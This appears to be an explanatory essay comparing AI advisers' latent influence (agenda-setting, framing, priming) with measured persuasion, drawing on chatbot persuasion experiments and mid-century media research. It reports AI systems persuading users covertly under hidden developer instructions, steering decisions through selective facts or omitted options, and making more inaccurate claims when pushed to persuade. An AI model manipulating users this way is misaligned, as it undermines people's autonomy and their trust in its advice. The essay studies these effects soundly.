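# Agenda-setting, framing and latent influence by AI advisers, compared with measured persuasion

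## What the dispute is about

An AI adviser is an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that people consult or write with when they form a view or make a decision. Experiments have shown that these assistants can change people's minds by arguing for a position. They may also influence people without arguing for a position, through the topics they raise, the considerations they stress and the words they supply. Researchers disagree about how much this second kind of influence matters.

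Suppose a city official asks an AI adviser how to cut traffic in the centre of town. The adviser suggests retiming signals, adding buses, raising parking fees and, last, introducing a congestion charge, which is a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. It recommends comparing these options by cost, speed and public acceptance, and it describes the charge as a new fee on motorists. The official copies the options and criteria into a memo, which the council debates. A researcher testing for persuasion would check only whether the official's view of a congestion charge had changed, and perhaps it hasn't. But the adviser has chosen the options, their order, the criteria and the wording, and the memo does not mention air quality.

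Officials already ask for this kind of help. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) describes thousands of pages of chat logs that two public broadcasters obtained from cities in Washington State. One employee of the city of Everett uploaded a draft ordinance on tenant protections and asked ChatGPT which policy questions the city should consider. Others asked it to draw up criteria for judging contracts or to suggest the main goals of a disaster recovery plan. Everett's council later approved updates to the city's long-term development plan that included large paragraphs written by ChatGPT.

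The logs don't show what these officials would have done without the tool, and some of them disputed its output. When ChatGPT summarised 29 public comments as showing concern about the pace of development, a staff member objected that their overall tone favoured more housing. The staff member could check that summary against the comments, but an option missing from a list is harder to notice.

### The worry, the skeptics' answer and the reply

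A default is how an assistant behaves when the user has not asked for anything different. Officials in thousands of towns may ask the same few models the traffic question. If one of those models tends to list congestion charges last, it does so in every town that uses it, which is more reach than any human consultant has.

*AI character is a big deal*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out this worry at length. The group expects AI systems to advise political leaders and company heads and to draft laws, and notes that developers have wide latitude over how those systems behave. It argues that even modest effects on each user could add up across hundreds of millions of conversations. The argument depends on users being open to more than one answer. Forethought's example is a person who asks an AI whom to vote for, with only weak initial views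 on the question and on how to think it through. Many different answers would satisfy that person, so the developer's defaults help determine which one the AI gives.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* adds that people who rely more on AI advice may do better than people who don't, in which case the advice reaches those with outsized influence. Broestl, Lange and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about single companies in *Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts*. They argue that assistants' embedded perspectives affect a firm's decisions and culture, and that firms should therefore choose those perspectives deliberately.

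Forethought offers scenarios rather than measurements, and it acknowledges the main objection, which is that user instructions and competition between developers may leave little room for an assistant's character to matter. Under this objection, a human usually makes the final decision, and an adviser's nudge is unlikely to outweigh market forces or a leader's priorities. Forethought replies that these limits are loose and that Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in meaningful ways.

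Skeptics doubt that AI persuasion amounts to much in real life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots change minds in experiments but calls this the easy part. Simon argues that it is difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in elections and on social media and found no sign of them. Tadepalli notes that people in experiments have signed up to listen and treat the AI as a trusted source. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, places today's systems between the median human and the median professional persuader, and gives more weight to an overall impression of the world than to contrived experiments.

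The skeptics' strongest evidence is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), an experiment in which stealth persuasion barely moved opinion. Stealth persuasion means arguing for a position during ordinary assistance without telling the user. Velez and colleagues think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a conversation that openly argues for a position (overt persuasion).

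Media sociologists may find this dispute familiar. Badouard (2026), in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter*, recalls that since Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld's work in the 1950s, sociologists have repeatedly found that the media have limited influence on opinion, and have attributed people's views primarily to the groups they belong to. The mid-century conclusion, known as minimal effects, was that mass media mostly reinforce existing views and seldom convert anyone.

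Others reply that the skeptics are measuring the wrong channel of influence. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) describe writing assistants as "subtle but powerful algorithmic agenda-setting technologies". They argue that even a model that avoids overt politics must select which framings, examples or arguments to present. If they are right, developers cannot solve the problem by instructing an assistant to withhold its opinions.

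Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, coined the term "latent persuasion" for a related effect. A model that produces some opinions more often than others makes those opinions easier to express, and people who wrote with such a model shifted their stated views towards those opinions. The idea extends older research on choice defaults, which found that people's behaviour depends on which option is convenient. Latent influence is the wider term, covering agenda-setting, framing and suggestion effects that users do not notice.

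The reply is stronger against some skeptics than others. It greatly weakens Simon's point about attention, because a person who asks for advice has already given the adviser their attention. Tadepalli writes only about communicating information and opinions directly, and expressly excludes cases such as an AI that manipulates a platform's recommendations, so Tadepalli could be right about persuasion even if latent influence is large. Linch's definition is much broader and includes making certain topics appealing or unpleasant to consider, but the experiments Linch reviews mostly had AIs argue a case or ask for money.

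Defenders of this reply also need studies of their own, because the fact that nobody has measured a form of influence is not evidence that it has a large effect.

### Where an assistant's defaults come from

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a large amount of text. Views common in that text tend to appear more often in its output, and Bhat and colleagues note that writing suggestions can inherit the biases and dominant opinions of the training material. For the traffic question, this probably favours the remedies people have written about most.

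Developers then train the model further to shape its behaviour, a stage known as post-training. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. These raters can affect the official's memo without having any view on traffic. If they like short lists, the assistant will learn to give short lists, which have to leave something out.

A hidden instruction is text that a developer, or a business that builds on the developer's model, can place ahead of the conversation without the user seeing it. Jakesch and colleagues used hidden instructions to build an opinionated assistant, meaning one set up to favour one side of an issue in its suggestions. Before each request they inserted a line telling the model to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad, and they removed the line before anything reached the screen. When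 a participant argued strongly for the other side, the model's suggestions still followed the participant, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the last sentence the person had written. They also tried to instil the opinion through further training, but those models did not produce it consistently.

That model was GPT-3, which is now old, and current assistants follow instructions far better. Still, the detail suggests that a default influences users least when they arrive with a firm view and state it.

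Users also influence the answers. According to Badouard, a chatbot's reply depends on the developer's training methods and moderation filters, but also on the wording of the question, earlier conversations and the personal information people have shared. Two officials with the same problem may therefore get different answers. Jakesch and colleagues also point out that a model may be opinionated by accident, and in ways that vary by user and product. A default can thus have effects that its developer neither intended nor knows about. These points complicate the idea that one company steers everyone in one direction.

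### Persuasion, framing, agenda-setting and priming

Political scientists who study framing often describe an attitude as a weighted sum:

A = Σ wᵢ × vᵢ

Here A is a person's overall attitude to something, and each i is one consideration that bears on it. The value vᵢ is how good or bad the thing looks on that consideration, and the weight wᵢ is how much the consideration counts. The weights add up to 1. Nobody does this arithmetic in their head, but the formula separates kinds of influence that are easy to confuse.

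Say the official has two considerations about a congestion charge. Clean air counts for it, at +4, and the cost to drivers counts against it, at −3. With equal weights the official is very slightly in favour.

| | Clean air | Cost | Attitude to the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 0.5 × 4 | 0.5 × (−3) | +0.5 |
| After persuasion | 0.5 × 4 | 0.5 × (−1) | +1.5 |
| After framing | 0.3 × 4 | 0.7 × (−3) | −0.9 |
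| After agenda-setting | – | – | none, as the charge never comes up |

In this model, persuasion changes a value. For example, the adviser argues that discounts will protect poorer drivers, the official is convinced, and the cost moves from −3 to −1. Simon means this kind of change when he defines persuasion as changing minds through reasons that people can inspect and reject.

Framing uses selection, emphasis or wording to influence which considerations people weigh when they judge an issue. The adviser calls the charge a fee on motorists and discusses household budgets first, without disputing anything or adding facts. The official still rates clean air at +4 and the cost at −3, but the cost now gets 0.7 of the weight, so the official moves from mild support to opposition.

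Agenda-setting is influence over which issues or options people think about and regard as important. In its extreme form, the adviser leaves an option off the list, so the official never evaluates it. This doesn't change the official's values or how the official weighs them.

Priming means changing the standards people use to judge a leader or policy by making some issues more prominent. Suppose the official rates the mayor −2 on traffic and +3 on the city's finances. With equal weights, the mayor scores +0.5 overall. After a month in which every conversation has been about traffic, the weights might be 0.8 and 0.2, and the mayor would score −1. Framing also changes weights, but it does so by tying a consideration to the issue under discussion. Priming only requires that a topic has been on the person's mind, so it can change the official's opinion of the mayor even if nobody mentions the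 mayor.

Some scholars have treated priming and framing as parts of a broad concept of agenda-setting. Scheufele (2000) argued that the three should be kept apart because they are different approaches with different roots in psychology. Keeping them apart is also useful in studying AI advisers, because an ordinary persuasion test would catch some of these effects and miss others.

Measured persuasion is the change in people's stated attitude on a chosen issue after they see a message or have a conversation, compared with a control group. It includes any change in A, whatever the cause. If a researcher asks about the congestion charge, the framing effect in the table appears as a drop of 1.4, which is larger than the gain from persuasion. So "wrong channel" is too strong a description of framing, at least when the researcher asks about the issue the adviser framed.

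The test fails completely for agenda-setting. When the researcher asks the official about a congestion charge, the question itself puts the charge on the agenda. The official thinks about clean air and cost for the first time and answers +0.5, the same as someone in the control group. The measured effect is zero, even though the official would never have considered the charge without the question.

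The model's distinction between weights and beliefs is sometimes unclear. If an adviser mentions that a charge would also reduce noise, and the official had never thought of noise, one could say either that the official's weight on noise rose from zero or that the official gained a new belief. Advisers constantly raise new considerations like this, and reasonable people will classify the effect differently.

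### How researchers measure an effect

In a survey experiment, researchers recruit participants, assign them a message or a conversation and question them about it, usually soon afterwards. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) is a typical case. Participants rated their agreement with statements about British politics before and after a conversation. In the treatment group, the AI had instructions to argue for a set position using one of eight randomly chosen strategies. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the treatment group's average opinion afterwards minus the control group's.

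This design can produce a demand effect, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the researchers want. Jakesch and colleagues tried to reduce it by not asking their main question immediately after the writing task.

A field experiment is also randomised, but it runs during people's ordinary use of a medium or product. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had 3,160 participants use chatbots for eight weeks, and the covert arguments appeared only when the topic came up naturally. This makes the experiment more realistic, but researchers don't control how much of the treatment each person receives, so a small result can mean that people resisted the arguments or that they rarely saw them.

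Researchers usually report the size of an effect in one of two units, both of which can be called "points". On a scale from 0 to 100, a shift of 10 points means the average answer moved by 10, which can happen without anyone changing sides. Simon, who reports a shift of about that size from a large British study, compares it to someone who enters a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. On a yes-or-no question, a shift of 10 percentage points means 10 more people in every hundred say yes.

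To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a shift of 10 points is 0.4 standard deviations. This unit has no fixed conversion to percentage points, because the number of people who switch sides depends on how many were close to switching. A single overt conversation in the eight-week study shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, which the study equates to 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question. If opinions followed a bell curve centred on the dividing line, the same shift would move only about 14 in 100 people across it.

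An experiment's setting and the outcome it measures are separate choices. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran their test over weeks of ordinary use instead of within a survey, but they still measured attitudes to an economic policy. To test the traffic case, a researcher would randomly assign officials different versions of an assistant and count which options and criteria appeared in their memos, without needing to ask their opinions on congestion charges.

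## Persuasion experiments and the skeptics' case

Researchers have had tens of thousands of people talk with AI models that openly argue for a position, and on average people's stated views move towards it. Skeptics doubt that much of this persuasion would happen outside experiments, where nobody recruits people to have these conversations.

### How a persuasion experiment works

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, a chat with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. They did not tell participants which kind of partner they had.

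The first rating lets researchers compare people who started from the same place, which makes the estimate more precise. Random assignment means that the groups differ only by chance before the conversation. A control group is needed because ratings drift even when nobody argues. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had people name a conspiracy theory they believed and then talk to an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by 14.6 points out of 100. In the control group, where people talked to an AI about firefighters, medical care or cats and dogs, belief fell by 1.4 points, probably because people who give a very high rating tend to give a slightly lower one next time. The argument itself therefore accounts for about 13 points.

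### What makes an AI persuasive

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses. Simon puts the number of participants at more than 42,000. A 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted readers' views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by about 9. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

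The researchers varied most of the things that people fear might make an AI persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. They estimated that ten times as much computing power in training would add about 1.6 points. Instructions made more difference. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6. Moral reframing (recasting an argument in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (which relies on long, sympathetic conversation) both did worse than the bare instruction to persuade, despite their good reputation among campaigners.

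The team then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Versions of the AI that made more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim, and claim counts explained 44% of the variation between versions. But accuracy suffered, with one version of GPT-4o making accurate claims 62% of the time when told to provide information and 78% of the time otherwise. Telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look more like a side effect of making many claims than the cause of the persuasion.

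Hackenburg and colleagues' later experiments are a stronger test of this explanation. The AI was more persuasive than each of five groups of human persuaders, even though the researchers offered them cash prizes and, in most cases, let them prepare.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
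| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and began almost at once, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran another version in which the AI had to match the debaters' length and speed. The AI then made 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is good evidence that volume matters, though the limits didn't only reduce the number of claims. Participants also felt less understood by the slower AI and enjoyed talking to it less, but their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as far.

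In the last experiment, the AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Similar results come from real elections. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin and colleagues assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to an AI that supported a leading candidate. Tadepalli puts the effect on voters' preferences at several times that of a typical political advertisement. Costello and colleagues report that the effect in the Canadian and Polish experiments was much smaller when the researchers barred the AI from using factual claims.

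Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object that Lin and colleagues took their figures for advertisements from earlier experiments with different participants. They made the comparison directly, on whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. A campaign advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points and chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. (These figures count people who say yes.)

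They also found that some models persuade better than others when given the same task. In their second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 18.7% of people, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The margins of error on these averages are wide, but the order was the same on both issues they tested. An instruction to use information raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not shift people further, although this is only a correlation, and a model may cite more numbers to people who resist. The information-density result is therefore less general than the *Science* study suggests. Facts seem to help a great deal, but telling a model to add more of them can make it less persuasive.

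### Nobody has to listen

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in 1992. People must receive a message before they can accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, argue that AI research has concentrated on acceptance and neglected reception. Their point can be put as a product:

change in opinion = share of people who receive the message × average effect on those who do

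In a survey experiment the first term is close to 1, because the researchers pay participants for their attention. Outside survey experiments it can be tiny. Chen and colleagues placed advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. If the conversation moved each of those 73 people by 5 points, average opinion among everyone who saw the advertisement moved by about 0.04 points.

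Earlier research on campaigns gives skeptics reason to expect small effects. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found, using 49 field experiments, that contact from campaigns had minimal persuasive effects in American general elections. In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 randomised experiments in which political advertisements had small effects regardless of the message, the sender or the viewer. Both results fit the older conclusion in media research that effects are minimal.

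Chen and colleagues calculated the cost per persuaded voter by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the chance of persuading that person. They assumed that a conversation would have a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, roughly what they had measured five weeks after their own experiment. Finding someone on Meta and running the conversation cost $3.68, or $74 per persuaded voter. Recruiting people from a survey platform reduced the cost per persuaded voter to $48. For an ordinary YouTube video advertisement, which cost 5 cents per viewing, they estimated $100 per persuaded voter.

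Chatbots are cheaper per persuaded voter on these figures, and Simon repeats the comparison with almost the same numbers. But Chen and colleagues assumed that an advertisement would keep only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, while a chatbot would keep all of it. The 1% was the lowest answer from 12 experts they had asked how much of the advertisement's effect would survive, and the median answer was 14%. At 14%, an advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than a chatbot even if the chatbot keeps its full effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. Correcting it makes the skeptics' case stronger than the published prices suggest, at least for campaigns that have to seek out an audience.

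There is also little room to expand. Chen and colleagues estimate that reaching all 110,000 American users of the survey platform would win about 5,500 votes.

Tadepalli looked for the effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. If the advertisements had won over voters late in the campaign, we would expect Republicans to have beaten their polls. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because many other things affect elections and polls miss for many reasons. The advertisements were also one-way messages, without the live conversation that worked so well in the experiments.

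Text messaging is a closer match. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that use chatbots to hold thousands of conversations a day, both to learn what voters care about and to change their minds. By Tadepalli's account, one campaign told reporters that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about 3 in every thousand voters targeted. Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, and several had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

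These are mostly failures of reception. Simon's other bottleneck, that settled views are hard to shift, looks weaker in experiments. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of people who began by opposing a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Tadepalli suspects that people who volunteer for such studies don't hold their views strongly, and that may be true of many policy questions. But participants in Costello and colleagues' study didn't know when they enrolled that it concerned conspiracy theories, and they rated their belief at about 81 out of 100. After the conversation, 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory leaned towards disbelieving it.

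Skeptics can point out that most of the change in opinion fades, which matters to a campaign that persuades someone in spring and needs the change to last until autumn. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect.

### When the listener asks first

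All this assumes that a persuader has to find an audience, but an AI adviser already has one. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans turn to chatbots for information about elections. McQue cites a Pew Research Center survey which found that about half of American adults use chatbots, and that about 42% of those users search for information with them. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes campaigns' efforts to influence what chatbots say about candidates. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to run for office, said candidates have "more control than they realize" over those answers. That is one practitioner's opinion, but it suggests that campaigns think voters are turning to chatbots.

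Running each conversation cost Chen and colleagues about 5 cents, and nearly all their other spending went on recruiting participants. If people start the conversation themselves, the same 5-point effect costs $1 per persuaded voter. Even if only 14% of the effect survived outside the experiment, the cost would be about $7, the same as the corrected figure for an advertisement. The difficulty of getting people to talk to a chatbot makes it a poor tool for a campaign, but hardly affects the company that runs an AI adviser, because its users start the conversations.

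This calculation assumes that the adviser argues a case at length. Someone who asks about parking fees and gets a lecture on immigration will probably leave or switch providers. To keep its users, an adviser has to work its arguments into relevant answers, and when Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tried this for eight weeks, opinions barely changed. So an adviser that people consult doesn't have to find an audience, but its users may still hear little about any one issue.

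Decay also matters less when advice informs a single decision made soon afterwards. The city official who asks about traffic may write the memo that afternoon, so the advice can influence the memo even if the official's view fades by next spring. Similarly, people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment donated more straight after talking to the AI, but about four and a half months later the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision to give. Decay may also matter less for people who consult an adviser every week, since they may hear the same considerations again before the effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition sustains the effect or adds to it.

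### If the facts do the work

An adviser that gives information usually has no instruction to persuade. Whether that makes it harmless depends on how much of the effect comes from trying to persuade. Costello and colleagues tested this directly by running several versions of their conversation about conspiracy theories, changing one feature at a time.

In the standard version, the AI argued against the theory with reasons and evidence, and belief fell by 10.9 points. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the researchers told the AI to inform participants instead of persuading them. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference either. The effect dropped sharply only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, in which case belief fell by 3.8 points.

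The study could detect only large differences, of about 6 or 7 points, so an intention to persuade might still add a few points. The version without facts also differed in other ways. The AI used stories, analogies and appeals to sympathy instead, and Chen, Kalla and Le warn that forbidding a model to use facts may make it perform worse in general. The safest reading is that reasons and evidence together produced most of the effect, and that an openly persuasive manner was unnecessary.

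In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's belief had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. This makes the finding more relevant to ordinary use, where people often read only one answer.

Which facts an AI chooses may also matter more than how many it gives. Costello and colleagues told one version to be brief, which halved the length of its replies and cut its claims from about 26 to 18 per conversation. At the *Science* study's rate of 0.3 points per claim, the brief version should have reduced belief by about 2.5 points less than the standard version. Instead it reduced belief slightly more, and the range of plausible results excluded a shortfall that large. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different subjects and counted claims differently.

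Even when the AI was told to inform, its instructions called for facts and counterarguments that bore on the person's theory. When Costello and colleagues had another model rate the conversations, the informing version scored much lower on building rapport and about the same on facts and evidence. The researchers had removed the friendly, persuasive manner but kept a selection of facts that pointed one way.

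For most conspiracy theories a one-sided selection is fair, because the evidence is one-sided, but the evidence on congestion charges is mixed. One adviser could tell the official that such charges have reduced traffic, cleaned the air and paid for buses. Another could mention the cost to low-paid drivers, the expense of the cameras and the cities where voters rejected the idea. Every statement in both answers might be true, and neither adviser would need to be told to take a side. Each answer would leave the official with a different opinion of the charge, and the official would probably describe both as informative.

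This blurs the line between persuasion and selection, because the same fact can either change a value in the weighted-sum model or add a new consideration. Readers are also poorly placed to defend themselves. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, whether participants felt that the persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false. If people miss false claims they have read, they seem unlikely to notice facts that an adviser left out.

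The result weakens one of the skeptics' arguments. People ask chatbots for facts all the time, and such a request may be enough for a chatbot to influence them, even though it can't force them into a political debate. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related concern that developers of persuasive models could tilt public debate by deciding which positions those models will and won't argue for. Deciding which facts an ordinary answer includes could have a similar effect, possibly without developers intending it.

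But the result also shows that an ordinary persuasion experiment can detect the effect of which facts an adviser selects, as Costello and colleagues' experiment did for conspiracy theories, even if it would miss the effect of leaving out an option.

The effect may be small, however. In the *Science* study the AI made about 6 claims per conversation on average, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' later experiments about 37, always while arguing for one side. An everyday answer might instead make four claims in favour of a charge and three against. If each claim shifts opinion by 0.3 points on a 100-point scale, the extra claim would move the official by only that much, too little for any of these experiments to detect. That rate comes from one-sided conversations, so it is only a rough guide to an answer that leans slightly.

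## Agenda-setting research on the news media

Scholars of newspapers, radio and television had a similar argument decades before chatbots existed. They first looked for changed votes and found few. From about 1970 many of them studied instead which issues people thought important, and the news seemed to influence that a good deal. Both sides of the AI dispute draw on this history, with Badouard citing the early work as a reason for doubt and Bhat and colleagues borrowing the term "agenda-setting" from the later work.

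### Minimal effects

American social scientists began studying propaganda when fascism was spreading abroad and radio was reaching most homes. They feared that the public would be easy to manipulate. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) recount in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* that the public turned out to be very hard to persuade.

The best-known of these studies followed the 1940 presidential election in Erie County, Ohio. Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, who published it as *The People's Choice* (1944), had interviewers return to the same 600 or so voters about once a month from May to November, a design called a panel. *Radio Research 1942-1943* credits the design to a radio research office that wanted to test whether radio propaganda worked. Two ordinary polls show only the net change between them, so if 50 voters switch in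 each direction, the polls show no change, while a panel records all 100 switches.

Few panel members switched parties. Between May and October, 53% of the panel stayed with the party they started with, which Lazarsfeld and colleagues called reinforcement. Another 14% began undecided and settled on the party that their income, religion and place of residence predicted. Only 8% counted as converts.

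The study had no control group, so nobody can tell how many of the loyal 53% would have drifted away without the campaign. Some of the voters counted as "reinforced" may have stayed loyal anyway. Lowery and DeFleur, in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, add that some of the study's famous generalisations may hold only for Erie County in 1940.

Wartime experiments on soldiers had similar results, however. Carl Hovland and colleagues showed army orientation films to some units and not to others. The soldiers learned facts from the films, but their opinions changed much less, and their willingness to fight hardly at all.

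Joseph Klapper drew this research together in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), which later scholars usually cite for the view that mass media have minimal effects. Klapper argued that the effects were small because people choose what to read and hear, remember what suits them and talk it over with friends who mostly agree with them. He made an exception for new issues, on which people have no view to defend and no group to consult. That exception matters for AI advisers because people often ask for advice on subjects they have not thought about before.

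Researchers may also have found small effects because they measured exposure badly. Most surveys relied on people's own reports of how much news they followed, and these reports are unreliable. In a simple analysis, random error in such a measure shrinks the apparent effect:

measured effect = true effect × reliability of the exposure measure

If half of the variation in people's answers is random error, the reliability is 0.5 and the effect appears half its true size. *Messages Received* (Bartels, 1993) corrected for this kind of error in interviews from the 1980 presidential campaign and found several strong effects on opinion, especially from television news. Bartels also warned that self-reports can produce false effects, and thought surveys had seldom given convincing evidence of either large or minimal effects. The mid-century evidence for minimal effects is therefore weaker than its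 reputation suggests, but this doesn't show that the effects were large.

### What people think about

Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, suggested in 1922 that the press also influences people by giving them their picture of public affairs, most of which they cannot observe for themselves. Bernard Cohen, a political scientist, gave the idea its standard form in 1963, writing that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about.

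Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested this during the 1968 presidential campaign and published the results in 1972. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also counted the campaign stories in nine newspapers, magazines and network newscasts that served the town. Five issues dominated both the coverage and the answers: foreign policy, law and order, the economy, welfare and civil rights. The correlation between the emphasis in major stories and the voters' priorities was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

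Lazarsfeld and colleagues asked whether a campaign changes people's votes, whereas McCombs and Shaw asked whether the news affects which issues people name as important. McCombs and Shaw did not measure conversion, so their result does not show that it was more common than Lazarsfeld had thought. Both results can be true of the same voter, who might hear about crime all autumn, come to regard it as the country's main problem, and vote for the same party as always.

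Agenda-setting research showed how narrow the claim of minimal media effects was, but did not refute it. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey (1987), in *What Moves Public Opinion?*, called minimal effects a "curious notion" that had survived despite the agenda-setting findings. Those findings help people who argue that skeptics of AI persuasion measure the wrong channel, but they do not prove that the media change minds.

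### Cause and effect

Even a correlation of 0.97 doesn't establish that the news caused voters' priorities. The public may have set the agenda of the press, because editors need readers and have a good reason to print crime stories if they know readers worry about crime. Or crime may have risen, and reporters and voters both noticed. A single round of interviews cannot separate these explanations.

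Later researchers looked at timing. Ray Funkhouser compared news magazines, opinion polls and official statistics for the 1960s, and found that public concern followed the coverage more closely than it followed events. Coverage of the Vietnam War, for example, peaked before the war did. Events are therefore less likely to explain the whole pattern, but editors could still have been responding to their readers. In 1982, Iyengar and colleagues wrote that scholars still disagreed about the direction of influence, and even about whether anyone had demonstrated an effect.

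Researchers tested agenda-setting by altering television news. Residents of New Haven, Connecticut, answered a newspaper advertisement offering $20 and watched the news at Yale on four consecutive days. They believed they were seeing the previous evening's broadcast, but the researchers had cut some stories from the middle of the programme and inserted others from an archive. In the first experiment, 13 people saw a total of about 18 minutes of stories on weaknesses in American defence over the four days, and 15 saw none.

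Before the broadcasts, the 13 viewers ranked defence sixth among eight national problems. Afterwards they ranked it second, while its rank hardly changed in the other group. The difference in importance scores was less dramatic. On a scale from 4 to 20, the groups ended about 1.7 points apart after adjusting for each person's starting score. When several problems have similar scores, a modest rise can move one past the others.

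A second experiment, with 44 people, compared defence, pollution and inflation. Pollution rose from fifth to second among viewers who saw stories about it, and defence rose from sixth to fourth. Stories about inflation didn't change how important viewers thought it was. They had already scored its importance at 18.5 out of 20, so it had almost no room to rise. Another explanation, which fits some other agenda-setting research, is that people notice prices every time they shop and don't need the news to learn about inflation.

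These experiments had few participants and even fewer independent observations. Iyengar and colleagues randomised whole viewing sessions of five to ten people, who sometimes chatted during the broadcast, so only a few independent groups saw each version of the news. To limit demand effects, they told participants that the study was about how people evaluate news programmes, hid the key questions among many others, and waited a day after the last broadcast before asking them. No participant voiced any suspicion. In *News That Matters* (1987), Iyengar and Kinder reported a longer series of such experiments and an analysis of national surveys, and again found that extended coverage made issues more important to viewers.

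In the second experiment, viewers who remembered more of the stories did not change their priorities more. Viewers who silently argued against the stories changed theirs less, with a correlation of −0.40, and those who knew most about politics argued back most. If the same holds for AI advisers, an official who has worked on traffic for twenty years would be harder to steer than one who is new to it.

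### Is priming real?

Iyengar and colleagues also tested priming. They asked viewers to rate President Carter's overall performance and Carter's record on each problem. If a week of defence stories makes people judge a president by defence, the two ratings should be more closely related among people who saw those stories. They were:

| Problem | Correlation among viewers who saw stories about it | Correlation among other viewers |
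|---|---|---|
| Defence (first experiment) | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Defence (second experiment) | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Pollution | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Inflation | 0.63 | 0.39 |

With groups this small, chance could easily produce most of these gaps individually. Their consistency is stronger evidence, although in the first experiment ratings of Carter's competence went in the opposite direction. The inflation stories seem to have affected how people judged Carter without making inflation itself seem more important, an effect that asking only about importance would have missed.

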